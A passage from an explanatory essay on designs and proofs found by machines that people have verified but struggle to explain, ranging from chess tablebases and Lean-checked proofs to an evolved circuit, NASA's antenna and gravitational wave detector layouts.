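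The method does not describe concepts in words. The researchers wrote the descriptions themselves, and warn that these may not capture the whole idea. For the concept that the grandmaster partly learned, they say it isn't immediately clear what the example positions have in common. It may therefore be possible to teach a concept that neither the teacher nor the pupil can put into words.

### Perfect play that people can only partly summarise

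Chess also has endgame tablebases, whose advice is never wrong. A tablebase covers every position with up to a certain number of pieces, currently seven, and records the result if both sides play perfectly. A computer builds it by working backwards from every checkmate. It marks the positions from which a player can deliver checkmate, then those where the opponent can't avoid such a position, and continues until there are no more to mark. This process involves no judgement or learning, so its results count as verified in a way that AlphaZero's don't.

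Chess endings that people thought they understood turned out to be harder than the textbooks suggested. In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, let the American grandmaster Walter Browne play a queen against a rook, with the computer defending perfectly. Books treated this as a routine win, and the tablebase needed 31 moves, but Browne failed to win within the 50 that the rules allow. He studied the ending, tried again and won on the 50th move. In the 1980s another of Thompson's tablebases showed that two bishops generally beat a knight, contrary to a belief more than a century old, although the win can take 66 moves.

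The grandmaster John Nunn spent much of the 1990s turning tablebase results into advice that players could remember, and he succeeded for many endings. But nobody has found a plan that a person could follow in the longest wins, some of which take more than 500 moves. Anyone can look up each correct move without seeing any progress.

Experts' experience with tablebases therefore limits what the Go results can prove. Tablebases supply exact evaluations and complete lines, which Leela Zero does not, and experts have still learned only part of what they contain. Evaluations seem to help most where similar situations recur, as in Go openings. Shin, Kim and Kim suspect that professionals improved less in the middle game because its positions are so complex and vary so much between games.

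Nothing like a complete tablebase exists for full-sized Go. Husna (2024) built a set of Go endgames with known perfect solutions and found that KataGo had trouble matching an exact solver. When researchers use KataGo to show that people now play better, they show that people's moves have come closer to those that a very strong program rates highly, and that program still makes mistakes.

### Copying, playing better and knowing why

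Someone can copy a strong move without understanding it. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020), a longer account of the Korean research, also applied its measure to a match in which a professional had cheated with an AI. The measure records how closely a player's moves match the AI's, so it can't by itself show whether the player has learned or is copying.

To play better, people must choose good moves in positions where they have nothing to copy. Professionals' replies to unexpected moves are good evidence that they do, and the grandmasters' scores on new puzzles are weaker evidence. But people can learn a skill from examples and corrections without being able to explain it, and players were not asked for their reasons in any of the large Go studies.

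Someone who knows why a move works can say what would make it fail. The grandmaster's remark about the pawn on h6 passes this test. In one continuation, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop and comes out ahead, because the advanced pawn has left Black's king exposed. If the pawn is still on its original square, the same sacrifice loses. This explanation justifies the move, whether or not AlphaZero's network arrived at the move that way.

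Researchers could test for this kind of knowledge on a larger scale by showing professionals a machine's move, changing one detail of the position, and asking whether the move still works and why. A strong program could check whether they are right about the move, and other professionals could judge their reasons.

This knowledge is useful to a Go player but not essential, since someone who plays an opening well without knowing its exceptions will occasionally lose a game. But a programmer who learned AlphaDev's building block from examples in the same way, without learning its precondition, could lose a user's data.

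## Algorithms and proofs accepted on a computer check and simplified later

A computer can check whether every step of a mathematical proof is valid, whereas a Go program's rating of a move is an estimate that a stronger program may revise. Once a proof has been checked, people can use the result while they look for the reasons behind it. Mathematicians have accepted results based on computer work since the 1970s, so some cases are old enough to show how long it takes to find those reasons.

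### What a proof assistant checks

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks formal proofs. Taylor (2026) writes in *Lean for the working mathematician* that the main attraction is Mathlib, a large library of mathematics already verified in Lean.

An author writes a theorem's statement in Lean and then supplies a proof. Lean reduces the proof to elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from earlier ones by fixed rules. A person doesn't have to read the proof but does have to check that the statement isn't subtly different from the intended one.

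In *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on the blog Xena, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard gives an example of a Lean statement that looks like Fermat's Last Theorem but is false. It says that for all natural numbers a, b, c and n, with n at least 3, aⁿ + bⁿ is never equal to cⁿ. Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so Lean would reject any proof of the statement. A statement that is accidentally too weak is more dangerous, because it can have a valid proof. Buzzard also found that in about 38 of the 290 papers with Lean code that OpenAI released in October 2026, the code did not cover the main claim at all.

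Reading a theorem's statement can also be hard. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the building blocks of all finite symmetry. The theorem's statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them all carefully.

The Riemann hypothesis was easier in this respect because its formal statement was already in Mathlib. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* more than a year before anyone had a proof. According to the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), two independent tools confirmed that Levent Alpöge's code proves exactly that statement. Lean's kernel had contained a bug earlier in the year, so volunteers also ran the proof through several checkers written in different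 programming languages. Two of these checkers have been formally proved unable to accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory is sound.

A computer check is stronger evidence of correctness than a human referee can give, but it doesn't show which steps matter most or whether the method would prove anything else. Three months before the Riemann proof, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that a major result might get a verified proof that nobody understood well enough to explain. Tao (2026), in *Mathematics in the age of AI*, says that after verification someone should write the proof up clearly, other mathematicians should absorb it into their own work, and textbooks should eventually present the result with "its right proof rather than its first proof". He considers that last stage the slowest and the most valuable.

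### The Robbins problem: a short proof that was hard to follow

In the 1930s Herbert Robbins asked whether three equations are enough to define Boolean algebra, the algebra of "and", "or" and "not". Two of the equations say that order and grouping make no difference when combining things with "or". With + for "or" and n for "not", the third is:

```
n( n(x + y) + n(x + n(y)) ) = x
```

Boolean algebra obeys this equation because the left side amounts to "(x or y) and (x or not y)", which is true exactly when x is true. The harder question was whether anything that obeys the three equations must also obey all the other Boolean laws, such as n(n(x)) = x.

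Mathematicians worked for about 60 years on the question of whether every Robbins algebra is Boolean. Steve Winker made it more tractable by showing that certain extra conditions would be enough for a proof. In October 1996 EQP, a theorem-proving program that William McCune had written at Argonne National Laboratory, derived one of these conditions after searching for about eight days.

The proof was short enough to check by hand, but its intermediate steps were long strings of nested n's, with no indication of why anyone would write them down. Bernd Dahn published a reworked version for human readers in 1998, and Louis Kauffman published one in 2001 that showed the structure with nested boxes. The proof therefore took two to five years to reach a form that people could follow comfortably. Both versions build on the machine's proof and do more to make its steps understandable than to show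 how a person might have thought of them.

### The four-colour theorem: fifty years of case analysis

In 1976, Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken used a computer to prove that four colours are enough to colour any map so that no two neighbouring countries have the same colour. This result is called the four-colour theorem.

Appel and Haken supposed that some maps need a fifth colour and considered the smallest of them. Certain arrangements of countries can't occur in that map. For example, it can't contain a country with only three neighbours, because one could remove that country, colour the smaller map with four colours, and put the country back in a colour its neighbours don't use. Appel and Haken drew up a list of arrangements, at least one of which must appear in every map. They then used a computer to show that none of these could occur in the smallest counterexample, which therefore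 can't exist. The list had more than 1,800 arrangements, which they later cut to fewer than 1,500, and the calculations took over 1,000 hours.

In the 1990s Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas tried to read the proof and gave up. They found it easier to make their own by the same method, and published it in 1997 with a list of 633 arrangements. Their version also gave a faster way to colour maps. Its running time grows as the square of the number of countries, while the older method's grew as the fourth power. In 2005 Georges Gonthier used Coq, an older proof assistant, to complete a formal proof based on theirs. This removed any serious doubt about correctness, 29 years after the original announcement.

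A specialist can explain the strategy and follow any single case. But nobody has given a reason why every case works out, other than that a computer checked them all, and there may not be a shorter one. If mathematicians had refused to use the theorem until someone explained it without a computer, they would still be waiting after 50 years. The legibility tax would have been the loss of the theorem itself, not just a delay in using it.

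### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

Matrices are grids of numbers, and multiplying two of them is one of the most common operations in computing. For grids of two rows and two columns, the schoolbook method takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven. If the rows of the first matrix are a, b and c, d, and those of the second are e, f and g, h, the scheme is:

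```
p1 = (a + d)(e + h)      p5 = (a + b)h
p2 = (c + d)e            p6 = (c - a)(e + f)
p3 = a(f - h)            p7 = (b - d)(g + h)
p4 = d(g - e)

top left    = p1 + p4 - p5 + p7      top right    = p3 + p5
bottom left = p2 + p4                bottom right = p1 - p2 + p3 + p6
```

Anyone can verify this by multiplying out. The top right entry, for example, is af − ah + ah + bh, which equals af + bh as it should. But the check doesn't show where the seven products came from.

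Strassen's scheme also works when the entries are themselves matrices, so programmers can split a large matrix into blocks and use the scheme repeatedly. With two levels of blocks, it multiplies two 4×4 matrices using 49 multiplications.

In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaTensor, which treated the search for such schemes as a game, reduced the 49 to 47. That scheme works only in an arithmetic where the numbers are 0 and 1, and 1 + 1 = 0. AlphaTensor also found a 5×5 scheme for the same arithmetic with 96 multiplications. Within days Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer had transformed that scheme into one with 95. They then developed a search that takes random steps from one correct scheme to another without any neural network. As with AlphaDev's sorting routines, people soon had a conventional method that could compete with the opaque one.

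In 2025, AlphaEvolve found a scheme for multiplying two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 scalar multiplications. A computer can verify the scheme almost instantly by checking 4,096 equations, one for each combination of an entry from the first matrix, an entry from the second and an entry of the answer.

If the entries are ordinary numbers, a method that Abraham Waksman published in 1970 takes only 46 multiplications, fewer than AlphaEvolve's 48. But Waksman's method relies on xy being equal to yx, which isn't true of matrices, so it can't be used on blocks of a larger matrix. AlphaEvolve's scheme can, and for very large matrices the number of operations then grows roughly as the matrix's width to the power 2.79, compared with 2.81 for Strassen's.

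A few weeks after the announcement, Jean-Guillaume Dumas, Clément Pernet and Alexandre Sedoglavic showed that the complex numbers were unnecessary. They transformed AlphaEvolve's scheme into an equivalent one with only rational coefficients, which works in any arithmetic that allows division by two, and reduced the number of additions. Anyone who had relied on the published form to judge where the scheme applied would have wrongly ruled out many safe uses. The three did not explain why 48 multiplications are enough or establish whether 47 might be.

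### Shortening the Riemann proof

The original Riemann proof consisted of more than 175,000 files, only one of which contained any comments, according to *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行* (Jay, 2026), a Chinese news report on the shortened version. Volunteers who analysed the files found that the final argument makes up 6.6% of the code, or more than a million lines. The rest builds tools for that argument, including a lot of established theory that Mathlib lacked.

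The way AI systems write proofs may also have added to the length. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) compared which earlier results human and AI proofs rely on, and found that the AI proofs tended to build up from basic tools where a person would cite a later, more powerful theorem. Proofs from separate AI runs resembled each other nearly twice as closely as they resembled human proofs.

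The volunteers tried deleting all the code that the final theorems never use, but this removed at most about 8%, and the trimmed version never compiled. Making the proof much shorter required rewriting it. Luke Sernau, a researcher at Anthropic, did this with colleagues and Claude. On 25 November 2026, five days after the original release, they posted a compact edition of about 76,000 lines and a readable one of about 300,000, with documentation and a guide. The readable edition is about four times as long as the compact one, so the shortest form of the proof is not the easiest to follow.

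The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful server. Jay reports that the compact edition takes one to two hours on an ordinary computer. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, confirmed the next day that the compact edition proves the same five theorems and that six kernels accept it.

Jay estimates that 76,000 lines would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics, scaling down from Alpöge's statement that a written version of the original ran to 250,000 pages. But Landymore reports that Alpöge later called that number a joke. The written version is about 60,000 pages long, which would lower the estimate to about 310 pages. Neither estimate is very reliable, because rewritten code may not have the same number of lines per page.

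### What mathematicians understand of it so far

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It says that all the zeros of this function, apart from some well-understood ones, lie on a single line, the critical line. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), a guide to the Lean code, describes an argument built on sums over primes such as this one:

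```
G(y) = [sum over n ≤ y of Λ(n)(y/n − 1)] − y log y + (1 + γ)y
```

Here Λ(n) is log p if n is a power of a prime p, and zero otherwise, and γ is a constant of about 0.577. For y = 10, the prime powers 2, 3, 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 contribute about 9.11 and the remaining terms about −7.25, so G(10) is 1.86. If the Riemann hypothesis holds, G(y) is always within about 0.046 times the square root of y of 1.84. At y = 10 that limit is 0.15, and G(10) is 0.02 away.

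The proof has three parts:

- Number theory gives an upper bound on certain combinations of such sums, valid throughout arbitrarily late stretches of the number line.
- Analysis shows that a zero to the right of the critical line would conflict with this bound.
- The zeros are symmetric about the line, so if there are none to the right, there are none to the left.

Specialists understand the last two parts well. The difficulty is in the bound, which the proof obtains with chains of about √x "theta lifts", operations that carry highly symmetric functions from one setting to another.

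Readable accounts of the proof leave the same bound unproved. Rubinstein wrote a guide with the help of Claude and two other AI systems, and by 22 November it was 265 pages long. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, an upper bound on a weighted sum over prime powers, and reduces that inequality to thirteen hypotheses, none of which it fully proves. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026), posted on 2 December, gives a much shorter derivation, but its abstract says that it does not derive the necessary arithmetic bound. Mathematicians could therefore see how the theorem follows from the bound, and they knew from Lean that the bound holds, but nobody had yet written a readable explanation of why it holds. Buzzard had said in late November that "we don't even know why the theorem is true", a remark quoted in *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026).

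The guides could also contain mistakes that the Lean check would not catch. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* found that OpenAI's Lean proof about the equations of fluid flow does not match the written proof published with it. Rubinstein's guide reduces this risk by stating which inputs it takes from the Lean code and which parts have not yet been written up.

A proof isn't this hard to read just because a machine made it. Alpöge and colleagues released two other AI-assisted proofs on the same day, both about fluid flow. In *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Tao (2026) ranked the three by how well people had digested them. The proof about the Euler equations came first because it was already readable, followed by the Navier–Stokes proof and then the Riemann proof. The Navier–Stokes proof still needed a proper write-up,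 but its strategy was clear because it followed one of the routes specialists had expected to work.

A related machine-made result got a textbook-style proof much faster. In August 2026 Alpöge and Ralph Furman used Claude to prove that slightly more than two thirds of the zeta function's zeros lie on the critical line. The previous record was slightly more than five twelfths. *Simple zeros of the Riemann zeta-function* (2026) lists a new proof by Lamzouri from the following month. In November Ye gave another proof, based on two older papers, in *Zeros of the Riemann Zeta Function on the Critical Line* (2026), and asked whether mathematicians could have combined those papers 26 years before Claude's proof. If so, the reasons for the result were already available and people mostly had to recognise them. The full Riemann proof draws on far more. Torres reports that one number theorist thinks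 it uses most of the number theory of the last 50 years, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects distilling its ideas to take years.

People don't have to wait that long to use the theorem. In the 1970s Gary Miller devised a fast test for whether a number is prime, but its guarantee depended on the generalized Riemann hypothesis. In a later version by Eric Bach, testing a 100-digit number means trying at most about 106,000 smaller numbers. The guarantee now holds, although the practical gain is modest because since 2002 mathematicians have had another fast test that doesn't need the hypothesis. To use the proof's methods on other problems, however, somebody has to understand them.

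Experts could vouch for Alpöge's proof, which they couldn't read, but not for a rival proof that they could. Alessandro Masullo had written the rival, a 940-page proof of the same hypothesis, without AI, and another expert had been reading it for months. Ravi Vakil posted it on the day of Alpöge's release, and about eight hours later he added that several people had used AI models to find problems in it.

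### A spanning tree algorithm simplified before publication

A minimum spanning tree is the cheapest set of links that connects every point in a network. If three towns could have roads between them costing 1, 2 and 3 million, the tree consists of the two cheaper roads. Computer scientists had wanted for decades to know whether an algorithm that makes no random choices could always find the tree in linear time, meaning time proportional to the number of possible links. A randomised algorithm had achieved linear time in the 1990s.

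In 2002 Seth Pettie and Vijaya Ramachandran published an algorithm and proved that it was as fast as any non-random method could be, to within a constant factor. People understood every step of the algorithm but did not know its running time.

Khanna, Putterman and Song (2026) settled the question in *A Deterministic Linear Time Algorithm for Minimum Spanning Tree*, posted on 23 November. If their algorithm uses the weights only by comparing them, as the classic form of the problem requires, then Pettie and Ramachandran's algorithm must also run in linear time. On his blog, Aaronson quotes their statement that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI" (OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra). Their own contribution was to verify, simplify and clarify those ideas.

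They did this work before releasing the algorithm, although no rule required it, so their explanation describes the version that other people will use.

### How long checking and explaining took

| Result | Found | Checked | Explained | By whom | Still unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robbins problem | 1996 | 1996 | 1998–2001 | Dahn; Kauffman | How a person might have found the steps |
| Four-colour theorem | 1976 | 2005, in Coq | Shortened in 1997 | Robertson, Sanders, Seymour and Thomas | Why every case works out |
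| 4×4 matrices with 48 multiplications | 2025 | 2025 | Partly, in 2025 | Dumas, Pernet and Sedoglavic | Why 48 are enough, and whether fewer would do |
| Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 21 November 2026 | In outline only | Rubinstein; Holtz | Why the central bound holds |
| Minimum spanning tree | 2026 | Before publication, by its authors | 23 November 2026 | Khanna, Putterman and Song | Too early to say |

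Formal checking has become much faster. The four-colour theorem was formally checked only after 29 years, while the far longer proof of the Riemann hypothesis was checked in one day. No similar change is evident in these cases in how quickly people understand a proof that is unlike anything they know. Where explanation was quick, as with the two thirds of the zeros, it could draw on methods that specialists already had. The length of a proof is a poor guide to how long explaining it will take, since the Robbins proof was very short and still took years. Nor can anyone tell in advance whether waiting for an explanation will bring one, as it would have for the Robbins problem, or whether people will still be waiting, as they would be for the four-colour theorem.

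## Circuits, antennas and physics experiments that were hard to explain

A machine-checked proof uses only rules that people have written down, but nobody can list every physical effect that might matter in a circuit or an antenna. If a search tests candidate designs on real hardware, the winning design may rely on an effect its developers didn't know about, and they have to find that effect before they can explain the design.

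### A circuit that timed tones without a clock

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1996) describes a search of this kind at the University of Sussex. Adrian Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by holding its output at five volts for one and at zero for the other.

Thompson used a field-programmable gate array, a chip that software can rewire. It has a grid of small cells, which normally perform logical operations, such as "and", on signals from their neighbours. His search controlled a 10-by-10 corner of the grid, and a string of 1,800 bits determined what each cell did and where its signals came from and went.

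The task is easy with a clock, since a circuit can count the ticks in each cycle of the tone. Thompson provided no clock or other timing components. A signal passes through a cell in less than five nanoseconds, whereas one cycle of the lower tone lasts a millisecond, at least 200,000 times as long. Many people thought the cells could not tell the tones apart on their own.

The search started with 50 random strings. A computer configured the chip with each string, played it five half-second bursts of each tone, and scored the string by the difference between the average output voltages for the two tones. It then kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and randomly altering the higher-scoring strings. By about generation 4,100, the output was steady for both tones. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks, during which Thompson worked on something else.

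To find out which cells mattered, Thompson held as many cell outputs constant as he could without affecting the circuit's behaviour. Only 32 cells were left. Some of these had no connected path to the circuit's output, yet the circuit worked less well when they were held constant. In one case, performance fell severely although the cell's output wasn't connected to anything. Thompson thought such cells probably influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling, neither of which appears in a circuit diagram.

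The circuit also depended on its surroundings. When Thompson moved it to another region of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. It worked perfectly over the 10-degree temperature range that occurred during the search, but at 23.5°C or 43°C its output for one of the tones flickered. Thompson's general explanation was that, without a clock, the circuit's only time reference is the electrical behaviour of its components, which varies with temperature and from one piece of silicon to the next.

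### What the 1999 analysis explained

Three years later, Thompson and Paul Layzell published an attempt to work out the rest. They began by pretending that every cell was an ordinary logic gate, which let them draw a logic diagram and divide the circuit into three parts. Whenever the input was high, parts A and B settled into a fixed state within 20 nanoseconds, and part C held the output steady.

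The input stays high for 50 microseconds at a time in the faster tone and 500 in the slower one. Thompson and Layzell found that the circuit could classify a single pulse by its length, giving the right answer within 200 nanoseconds of the pulse ending. This made the circuit more puzzling, because something had recorded the pulse's length while the whole circuit appeared to be idle.

The researchers looked for hidden activity during the pulse, but power consumption dropped to its resting level. They routed internal signals to the chip's pins and saw no changes, and a detector they built on the chip to catch very brief signals caught none. They also simulated the circuit and rebuilt it from separate chips, but neither version could distinguish the tones.

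The circuit's ancestors were more informative. The first one to respond to the tones at all began to oscillate after each pulse, at one of two rates depending on the pulse's length. Its immediate predecessor had the same logic diagram but always oscillated at the same rate, so the diagram did not show what caused the difference.

Thompson and Layzell could explain what happens after a pulse. Part A starts to oscillate in one of two ways, and parts B and C turn the first 100 nanoseconds of that oscillation into a steady output. They reproduced this stage in simulation. The mysterious unconnected cells lie beside or on the path of the signals leaving part A, where small delays are crucial. Changing those delays in the simulation had much the same effect as interfering with the cells.

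The researchers could not explain what sets part A's starting state. Their best guess was that some stray capacitance, an unintended store of electric charge, slowly charges or discharges during the pulse. They had ruled out most other explanations, including heat from the circuit itself.

Even so, the analysis let Thompson and Layzell assess a risk that they could not assess by testing. Some circuits with feedback run normally for a long time and then suddenly change their behaviour, which a few seconds of testing would probably miss. They judged such a failure highly unlikely in this circuit, because every high half-cycle of the tone returns its logic to the same fixed state. But predicting how well the circuit would work on another chip would require the part of the explanation that they lacked.

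Other circuits from similar searches were also hard to analyse. Salon's *When machines breed* (2004) quotes a 2002 paper by Layzell and Jon Bird, who had trouble finding out exactly how their machine-made oscillators worked.

### An antenna that flew on its measurements

Nobody had to rely on Thompson's experimental circuit, but NASA put a machine-made antenna on its Space Technology 5 mission, whose three satellites launched on 22 March 2006.

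The engineers, Linden, Hornby and colleagues, began with numerical requirements. For example, the signal between 40 and 80 degrees from straight up had to be at least as strong as that of an ideal antenna radiating equally in every direction. The antenna had to fit inside a cylinder about 15 centimetres high and wide. The engineers chose the general form, a bent wire with four identical arms, and a program searched for the bends. It built each candidate from instructions such as "add a wire of this length" and "turn by this angle", then scored it in a simulator. According to SpaceNews, the initial design took the computer about 10 hours.

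NASA then moved the satellites to a lower orbit, so the antenna also had to work straight up. The four-arm design couldn't do this because its symmetry leaves no signal in that direction. The engineers changed the form to a single arm without branches and ran the search again. They had a new antenna in less than a month, and tests in an anechoic chamber, a room that absorbs radio reflections, confirmed that it met the requirements.

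A contractor had already designed a conventional helical antenna for the mission. Each satellite needed two antennas, so the engineers compared pairs on a mock-up. Two helical antennas achieved 38% efficiency, a helical antenna paired with a machine-made one achieved 80%, and two machine-made antennas achieved 93%. The machine-made antenna also took about three person-months to design and build, compared with five for the helical one.

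The engineers understood antenna physics well enough to simulate this design, and they knew why the four-arm version failed. They also knew that this design saved work because it didn't need a phasing circuit, the component that coordinates signals in the helix. But Linden and colleagues don't give a reason for any particular bend in the wire. They describe the shape as unusual, organic-looking and unlikely to have come from an expert.

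Measurement was a good substitute for that explanation because the antenna used two known frequencies and engineers could measure its signal in every direction that mattered. Unlike some circuits with feedback, a passive wire also has no internal state that might change after weeks of normal operation. If NASA had refused to fly the antenna until someone explained each bend, the obvious alternative would have been the contractor's much less efficient helix.

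### Radio chips with unfamiliar shapes

Researchers now use similar searches to design the metal structures that guide high-frequency signals on chips. Engineers usually start with a familiar layout of standard elements and adjust its dimensions, according to *Deep-Learning-Based Inverse-Designed Millimeter-Wave Passives and Power Amplifiers*. In *Deep-learning enabled generalized inverse design of multi-port radio-frequency and sub-terahertz passives* (2024), Karahan, Liu and colleagues used deep learning to generate a structure from the required electrical behaviour, without choosing a layout first.

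The clearest gain is speed. Karahan and colleagues report that their method designs both single structures and complete broadband circuits in minutes, whereas conventional design can draw on years of expertise. Evidence of better performance is less clear. In *Deep Learning Aided Modelling and Inverse Design for Multi-Port Antennas*, a related paper on antennas whose surfaces can take almost any shape, Karahan, Shao and Sengupta say only that unintuitive designs could outperform standard ones.

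According to Electronics For You's *AI-driven design of advanced wireless chips*, Kaushik Sengupta, who works on the Princeton designs, said that the AI sometimes produces elements that don't work as intended, so people still have to oversee it. An engineer knows what each element of a standard layout should do, but has to simulate or measure an unfamiliar pattern of metal as a whole.

Later work has made such devices easier to manufacture. In May 2026, FAMU-FSU College of Engineering's *Engineering Researchers Use AI and 3D Printing to Reinvent Microwave Circuit Design* announced 3D-printed microwave devices that keep working well despite small manufacturing variations. This tolerance removes one of the worst problems with Thompson's circuit, but it doesn't explain the devices' shapes.

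### Gravitational wave detectors that took months to understand

Researchers have got further with detectors for gravitational waves, which are ripples in space and time from events such as black hole collisions. The LIGO observatory detects them by sending laser light down two four-kilometre arms at right angles. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

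*Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (Krenn, Drori and Adhikari, 2023; published in *Physical Review X* in 2025) describes a search for better detector layouts. The program, Urania, starts from a grid of mirrors and beam splitters, which divide a beam of light in two. Making a mirror fully transparent has the same effect as removing it, so the program can change the layout by adjusting numbers. A three-by-three grid has up to 187 of these numbers.

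After about 1.5 million processor-hours, Urania had found at least 50 designs more sensitive than Voyager, a next-generation LIGO design. The researchers had first tuned Voyager's settings for each target, so the gains below come from new layouts and not just better settings.

| Target | Frequencies | Largest simulated gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| General use | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
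| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

Average gains are smaller, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of mergers. But the volume of space a detector can observe grows as the cube of its sensitivity, so a gain of 4.1 times would reveal about 69 times as many events. These comparisons leave out thermal noise, the tiny movements of the mirrors caused by heat.

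In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, the physicist Rana Adhikari recalls that the first designs were incomprehensible and "just a mess". The team made them understandable mainly by removing things. They tried making each component as transparent or as reflective as possible, and kept the change if sensitivity barely dropped. They also removed unnecessary spaces, replaced groups of mirrors with a single mirror where one could do the same job, and then optimised what was left.

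This revealed parts with recognisable functions. Most of the designs they examined feed laser light into the arms from the far ends instead of splitting one beam at the corner. These designs respond to a gravitational wave in the same way as LIGO, but operators have one fewer thing to keep aligned.

The general-use design also has a three-kilometre filter for the outgoing light, which reduces the noise caused by light pushing on the mirrors. Krenn and colleagues recognised this as a method that theorists had already proposed, except that the filter returns a little of the light to the arms. They compared the design with a version whose filter was sealed and found that this leak improves sensitivity at 30 Hz by a factor of 1.4. Quanta Magazine reports that it took months to understand a design with a similar three-kilometre addition, and that Russian physicists had developed the underlying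 theory decades earlier. Adhikari estimates that LIGO would have been 10% to 15% more sensitive from the start if its builders had known the ideas in the machine's designs.

In a test possible only in a simulator, the researchers gave every mirror in the supernova design infinite mass, so that light could no longer move the mirrors. The signal became about a thousand times weaker, while the noise fell only slightly. The design therefore works by letting light move mirrors with very little mass, which amplifies the signal much more than the noise.

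The detector design for the aftermath of mergers was the least intuitive of the three. Krenn and colleagues deliberately gave up a factor of two in sensitivity to simplify its layout. If that loss applied across all the relevant frequencies, the detector would register only an eighth as many events as the original. A simpler detector is also easier to build, so the sensitivity was not given up purely to make the design easier to understand. Engineers could still build the original, but then the explanation would describe a simpler, related design instead of the detector in use.

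The paper explains only these three designs in detail. When the journal version appeared in 2025, *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light, said that many of the machine's tricks were still "completely alien" to the researchers. Klimesch and Krenn argued in *Computational Discovery of Interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2026) that understanding such designs will require new tools for analysing them.

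Finding the designs has meanwhile become much faster. In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors*, Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to predict the results of the slow simulator. They used the simulator only to train the network and check the designs it proposed. Within hours, this method found better designs than direct optimisation found in five days.

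The most recent search also simplifies some of its results. In *ADAPT for Science*, Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents choose promising starting points from 15,409 earlier design records and improve the search method. Across eight new layouts, the average error score was 55% lower than with the best conventional optimiser. In one example, three branches of the detector faded to almost nothing. The researchers call this change physically interpretable, but it shows only which branches the detector can work without, not why the others work so well.

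### Which obstacles can be overcome

Thompson's circuit was hard to explain because it measured time using a continuous physical effect, which a diagram of ones and zeros left out. The supernova detector also relies on continuous physics, in its light and moving mirrors, but it has a good explanation because its designers had equations that reproduced its behaviour. They could switch off one physical effect in the equations and see what changed, whereas Thompson and Layzell had no simulation in which their circuit worked.

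A design is hard to describe when none of its parts has a function of its own. In a bent wire antenna, the current in each section affects the others, and the same is true of an irregular metal pattern on a chip. The general-use detector was also hard to follow at first, but the researchers could see its functions once they had removed the components it didn't need. A single wire has much less that can be removed. Thompson's circuit turned out to have three parts, although nothing in the search encouraged separate parts, and what remains unexplained happens inside one of them.

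Whether people can understand a design can depend as much on how researchers represent it as on the design itself. Krenn's quantum optics program MELVIN produced experiments that took days or weeks to understand. Scientific American reports that people could understand the output of MELVIN's successor, THESEUS, almost immediately. A later program, PyTheus, represents experiments as networks of points and lines. It found a way to link two particles that had never interacted, but the layout was so unfamiliar that Krenn was convinced it was wrong. Quanta Magazine reports that a separate mathematical analysis showed it should work, and a team in China built it in 2024. The programs that generate whole families of experiments go further, because a physicist can read the general pattern directly.

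Nobody in these cases has fully overcome the problem of designs that depend on one chip or temperature. A design that is sensitive to small changes can still be explained. Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design* says that some beam splitters in the new detectors must be accurate to about 0.1%, yet the general-use detector has been explained. Its reflectivities are all listed, and researchers can vary them one at a time. Thompson's circuit, however, measured time using a property that nobody had listed. Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten chips at different temperatures and voltages, which would make it harder for a design to succeed by relying on the peculiarities of a single chip.

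The lack of an exact specification is a separate problem. AlphaDev's short sorting routines had to sort every ordering of the input correctly, so anyone explaining them knew exactly what to explain. Thompson scored his circuit on two tones on one chip and did not specify what should happen elsewhere. However, an exact specification does not guarantee an explanation. The antenna had precise numerical requirements, and its bends remain unexplained.

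Researchers can explain a design even if its score leaves something out, as the merger detector shows. Urania could use cavities (spaces between mirrors where light bounces back and forth) as short as 10 centimetres. Krenn and colleagues calculated that thermal noise was unacceptably high in the simplified designs that used short cavities to amplify the signal. Because they knew what these cavities did, they could lengthen them to at least five metres and optimise the designs again. Longer cavities reduce the noise by spreading the light over a larger area of each mirror.

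## Using a design without an explanation: what tests, proofs and rules put in its place

NASA could fly an antenna even though nobody had explained its bends, because engineers had measured its signal in every direction that mattered. Most designs have too many possible inputs to be tested this completely. People who use them without an explanation rely on four substitutes, listed here from the strongest guarantee to the weakest.

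| Substitute | What a good result guarantees | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Checking every input | The design meets its requirement on every permitted input | The requirement is wrong |
| Formal proof | The stated property holds for every input, under stated assumptions | The property leaves something out, or the real world departs from the assumptions |
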